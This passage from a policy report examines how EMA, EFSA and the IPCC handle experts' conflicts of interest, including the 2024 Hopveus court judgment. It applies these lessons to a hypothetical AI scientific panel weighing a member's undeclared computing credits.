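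The European Parliament's *Special report 15/2012 (2011 discharge)* recounts that Parliament asked the EU's Court of Auditors in 2011 to examine how agencies handled conflicts of interest, after press reports of several alleged cases. The auditors looked at the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) and the agencies for chemicals and aviation safety. According to FoodNavigator's *Best of a bad bunch* (2012), they concluded that "none of the selected agencies adequately managed" conflicts of interest, although EMA and EFSA had the most advanced policies. In April 2012, EMA began a procedure for punishing undeclared interests.

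Campaign groups have since accused EFSA of leaving loopholes. Testbiotech's *Conflicts of interest taint the independence of EFSA* (2024) objected that EFSA's new panel on genetically modified organisms included many researchers who had helped to develop such plants, some with links to industry. Testbiotech campaigns on genetic engineering and has a stake in who assesses it. EFSA generally treats research for universities and public institutes as compatible with membership, so the dispute is partly about what counts as a conflict, and checking the forms more thoroughly would not settle that part.

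### Who rules, and by what standard

The IPCC's conflict-of-interest committee consists of the elected members of the IPCC's Executive Committee and two legal experts from UN agencies. It rules on conflicts of interest among the IPCC's leaders. For authors, the leaders of each working group do the first screening, and the committee rules on difficult cases.

In March 2013 the committee reviewed 45 forms from the IPCC's leaders and found no conflict, according to the IPCC (2018). But it advised its own members to keep their IPCC role strictly separate from any role as a government delegate, and asked for special seating at the sessions where governments approve reports. In February 2026 the committee reviewed 46 forms and again found no conflict, according to the IPCC (2026).

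The IPCC's record of no conflicts is hard to interpret because the forms are secret. Its leaders may have few commercial interests, but its definition of a conflict is also narrow. It covers only current interests and treats a strongly held view as a bias rather than a conflict, and the IPCC manages bias by choosing authors with different perspectives. The committee also reviews its own members' forms, although members must recuse themselves from their own cases. Appeals go to the IPCC Bureau, whose members the committee reviews.

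EMA and EFSA leave the decision to the agency, which is less exposed to loyalty among colleagues. The table compares their current standards with the IPCC's:

| | IPCC | EMA | EFSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in an affected company | Declared if significant; a conflict may require a sale or recusal | No involvement | No membership, whatever the amount |
| Former job in industry | Not covered once the interest has ended | Members stay out of the former employer's products for three years | No membership for two years if the job was in the group's field |
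| Company money for research | Declared if significant | Members may take part but not lead work on the funder's products, if the grant went to their institution | Up to 25% of the relevant research budget |
| Experts whom nobody can replace | Authors may stay if the committee publishes the conflict and its reasons | May testify as "expert witnesses" but not join the discussion | May get a waiver for working groups, but not to chair or lead them |

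In 2025 the European Food Safety Authority processed 3,089 declarations of interest from its experts, found eight conflicts and excluded the experts concerned from the relevant groups. Four of the eight conflicts were in pesticides.

EMA's rules were looser when the Hopveus group met. Someone leading a company's trial could join the discussion of the "relevant medicinal product", but not the final deliberations or vote. EMA read this as restricting experts only on the drugs in their own trials, not on competing drugs, so it allowed both experts to take part.

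### What the Court decided about Hopveus

D & A Pharma lost its first case in 2022. The EU's General Court held that AD 04 and Hopveus were not competing products, because AD 04 was for patients who wanted to drink less and Hopveus was for those who wanted to stop. The court added that the group had reached its opinion collectively, and that the company had no evidence of a biased statement by either expert.

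The Court of Justice rejected this reasoning on 14 March 2024. EU law requires two kinds of impartiality. Subjective impartiality concerns whether a person is in fact biased. Objective impartiality requires the institution to offer "sufficient guarantees to exclude any legitimate doubt as to any bias". The Court applied the second test as follows:

- The experts' situation matters, not their behaviour. A company need not prove that an expert said anything biased, and could hardly do so when the deliberations are confidential.
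- A collective opinion does not cure the problem, because a member with a conflict can influence the others during the discussion.
- Ordinary members count as well as chairs and rapporteurs.
- An agency has wide discretion to balance impartiality against expertise, but a wish for more experts does not excuse restrictions too weak to guarantee an impartial procedure.

The Court also took a broader view of competition. A doctor might switch the same patient from one drug to the other as the symptoms changed, so the drugs could be rivals despite their different treatment goals. If they were rivals, the company behind AD 04 could gain from a refusal of Hopveus, and excluding its investigator from the vote would not be enough by itself.

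Under this test, recounting the votes without the conflicted members, as Lurie and colleagues did with FDA votes, could not make a decision valid, because those members would have spoken before the vote.

According to the press release *Marketing authorisations for medicinal products* (2024), the Court of Justice of the European Union set aside the lower court's judgment because of the experts' ties, but its direct reason for annulling the refusal of Hopveus was that EMA's committee had convened the wrong group. EMA had promised in its published guidelines that the committee would consult the standing advisory group for the drug's field if a company asked. D & A Pharma asked for the psychiatry group, but the committee refused because it thought specially chosen experts were better suited to its questions. The Court did not accept this as a valid reason. Having found that error, it did not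 rule on the company's other objections to the refusal.

The judgment could matter for the EU's Scientific Panel on AI because the right to impartial treatment in Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights applies to every EU body. A developer could make much the same argument as D & A Pharma if the Commission restricted its model after an alert from the panel, and the developer then discovered that a panel member was a consultant to its main competitor. Its case would be weaker if the AI Office had done its own full evaluation, since the Court stressed that the experts' opinion on Hopveus was potentially decisive.

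Courts offer less protection against bias in a developer's favour than against bias that harms it. A company that loses a decision has a strong reason to sue and usually the right to do so. If a member with shares in the developer helped to defeat an alert, the developer would have no reason to sue, and members of the public would struggle to show that the outcome affected them individually, which EU law generally requires before they can sue.

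### What EMA did next

EMA's neurology advisers met on 11 March 2024, three days before the judgment, to discuss Leqembi, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. By 22 March, EMA had responded to the judgment by annulling their advice because of possible conflicts of interest, which delayed the approval process, according to Citeline's *Leqembi's EU Approval Process Delayed Over Advisory Group COI Considerations* (2024). The Court's reasoning implies that EMA should discard such advice, as it did here, rather than recount the votes without the members concerned.

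EMA then rewrote its policy, effective May 2025. An expert with a current interest in a drug must now stay out of all work on drugs for the same condition, including both discussion and voting. The same limits apply to outside advisers and committee members. EMA's *Outcome of Public consultation on Policy 0044* (2025) reports that some respondents found the "same condition" rule too narrow, while an industry respondent feared it could be too broad.

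An AI panel would need an equivalent of "the same condition". Two language models that compete for the same customers are an easy case. A harder case is whether a consultant to a chip designer has an interest in a vote on a model that runs on a competitor's chips. The Court's test suggests asking whether the vote could move business from one chip company to the other.

### Sanctions

EMA's *Breach of trust procedure for competing interests and disclosure of confidential information* (2025) describes how the agency handles undeclared interests. EMA first gives the expert 14 days to explain the omission and may suspend an expert who does not reply. If the omission looks intentional or grossly negligent, the expert gets a hearing before a Breach of Trust Board, which can exclude the expert for a set period, among other measures. The expert then has 14 days to appeal to EMA's executive director,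 who has 21 days to decide. Whatever the outcome, EMA may review assessments in which the expert took part and order new ones.

In 2025, EMA investigated two experts for possible omissions from their declarations of interests. One had failed to declare financial interests, and the other had failed to declare a current consultancy for a drug company. Both interests were incompatible with working for EMA. The first expert gave up the financial interests, and the second stopped working for EMA. EMA opened no formal procedure in either case because it judged that neither expert had acted intentionally or with gross negligence.

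The system therefore removed both conflicts without punishing anybody. That is fair to an expert who made an honest mistake, but it weakens the deterrent. Someone who hides a consultancy may get to keep it, and if caught may lose only what they would have lost by declaring it.

American officials face heavier penalties. Breaching Section 208, the conflict-of-interest statute behind the share limits and waivers described earlier, carries up to a year in prison, or up to five years if the breach is wilful.

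A UN panel can't rely on such a threat, because it has no prosecutors and its members live under dozens of legal systems. A 1946 convention also gives experts on UN missions immunity from legal process for what they say, write and do in that role. If the AI panel's members count as such experts, the immunity protects them from legal action by governments that dislike their findings. It might also protect a member who hid a shareholding, unless the Secretary-General waived it.

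The remaining means of enforcement are removal and damage to reputation. The IPCC bars anyone who has not complied with its policy from taking part, which is a real loss for a climate scientist. The risk to reputation deters members only if conflicts become public, and the IPCC publishes a conflict only when it lets an author stay despite one. EMA reports its investigations each year without naming the experts, although its director may publish details of individual cases. The UN's AI panel has no express power to remove members and no public declarations of interest, so little deters its members except the risk that a journalist will discover a conflict.

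A panel has less power over states than over the people they nominate. If a government keeps nominating people with undisclosed ties, a panel can reject the nominees, but it cannot fine the government or suspend its vote. Only the member states can suspend a government's vote, as they did to Syria in the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The IPCC even lets the government that nominated an expert discuss the panel's concerns. A panel also depends on governments for money, and in the IPCC's case for approval of its reports, so it has reason to avoid a quarrel with them.

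### Privacy and accusations

Strict enforcement has drawbacks for experts. EFSA's forms cover the finances of relatives who did not themselves apply for a role, and EMA also asks about close relatives' interests. Publishing an expert's sources of income can expose the expert to harassment. A panel could reduce the intrusion by publishing the company's name and a range for the amount while keeping the relative's name confidential.

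Opponents can also misuse the rules. The InterAcademy Partnership warns that allegations of conflict or bias may damage reports even from fully competent panels. The Court's test makes some accusations easier to make because the accuser need not prove bias. D & A Pharma said that EMA had dissolved an earlier expert group because of irregularities the company had complained about. Dissolving the group may have been right, but a company that expects an unfavourable opinion could use such a complaint to gain time or a friendlier group.

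During the consultation on EMA's new policy, two drug companies and a patient organisation raised the problem of experts with a scientific bias, such as those who had spoken publicly against a company. EMA sensibly replied that excluding people for their past opinions would violate their freedom of speech and go beyond what impartiality requires. An AI panel that allowed such exclusions would soon receive requests to exclude anyone who had expressed a view on how dangerous AI is.

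### Are there enough experts without conflicts?

EMA's experience with its committees is fairly reassuring. When the stricter policy took effect, only four members of its committees and other groups had an interest incompatible with membership, and all four gave up the interest to stay. This fits Sah and Loewenstein's finding that many people will avoid a conflict if they can. Of EMA's 5,276 medicines experts, 971 declared indirect interests at the end of 2025, up from 403 a year earlier. Most of the increase came from a new duty to declare affiliations with universities and hospitals, and these affiliations rarely led to restrictions.

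The European Medicines Agency (EMA) expected little trouble in its committees because most of their members are longstanding employees of national medicines authorities. It thought outside specialists for its advisory groups might become harder to find, so it looked beyond people who run drug trials to doctors who treat patients with the same disease. It also kept expert witnesses for fields in which few people have the necessary knowledge.

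EFSA's eight exclusions may understate how many experts its conflict-of-interest rules keep out, because people who know they would fail the test may never apply. *EFSA's biological hazards work backed in survey* (Whitworth, 2025) reports that respondents described a shrinking pool of unbiased experts, due to conflict-of-interest policies, as one of EFSA's main challenges. Their responses are evidence of concern, but they don't show how many suitable people EFSA has lost.

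EFPIA, the European drug industry's federation, warned that strict readings of EMA's conflict-of-interest policy could worsen "significant workforce challenges" as research becomes more specialised, according to Citeline's *EMA’s Conflict Of Interest Rules Must Not Limit Access To Experts*. EFPIA's members pay for much of the work that creates the conflicts. Prescrire, a French journal that reviews medicines, denies that impartiality and good advice conflict, and calls it a myth that competing interests prove expertise. Both may be partly right, since a doctor without industry ties can often judge whether a drug helps patients but may know less about how its trial was run.

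AI governance bodies have fewer experts without conflicts to choose from than EMA does. Government AI institutes could eventually supply people like the national regulators on EMA's committees, but these institutes are only a few years old and have recruited from AI companies. AI also has no large group comparable to the doctors who treat patients without running trials. Security researchers and engineers at hospitals or banks can judge how a released model behaves, but few of them have trained one. An AI panel would probably need expert witnesses more often than EMA does.

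### A complaint about computing credits

Suppose a 60-member AI panel will vote in four weeks on whether to send an alert about a model. An alert needs a majority of all members. A rival of the cloud provider that hosts the model complains that a professor on the panel receives free computing credits from the provider and has not declared them.

The panel first reads the declaration form. If the form asked only about "financial support", the professor could honestly have left the credits out. If it used the IPCC's wording about equipment and facilities, the omission would be harder to excuse. The panel gives her 14 days to reply and asks her university for the award letter. The rival's motive justifies demanding documents, but the panel should still consider the complaint.

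The credits are worth €240,000 a year, according to the documents. They make up 20% of her €1.2 million research budget, which includes them, but 30% of the €800,000 budgeted for work on large models. EFSA's 25% limit applies to the relevant field, so she would exceed it. Under EMA's rules, a grant to her university would keep her from leading the assessment but not from voting. The Court's test of objective impartiality is probably stricter than EMA's rule here, because the company that pays for much of her research could lose income if the alert succeeds.

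Three people from outside the panel should make the ruling, to avoid the IPCC's problem of colleagues judging one another. They decide that she must stay out of the discussion and the vote. She may first answer written questions about the hardware, as an expert witness would. Because her absence would otherwise help the company, the panel also removes her from the count, so that an alert needs 30 of 59 votes instead of 31 of 60.

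An earlier alert about the same company is a harder case, because it failed with 29 votes after she argued against it. Without her, it would have needed 30 votes, so it would still have failed by one. But she may have persuaded a colleague, and a recount can't correct for that. The panel should discuss and vote on that alert again.

She says the omission was an honest mistake, and the evidence supports her. The panel publishes a corrected declaration and takes no further action. If she had hidden the credits deliberately, the body that appointed her could remove her, provided its rules allowed it.

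She appeals against the restriction. EMA's timetable allows 14 days to reply, 14 to appeal and 21 for a final decision, seven weeks in total, so the vote would take place before the appeal ended. Postponing the vote would leave a possibly dangerous model in use and benefit the company that gave her the credits. The panel should therefore vote on time without her, just as the IPCC keeps its rulings in force during a review. If she wins the appeal, the panel can publish that decision and vote again if her absence could have affected the outcome.
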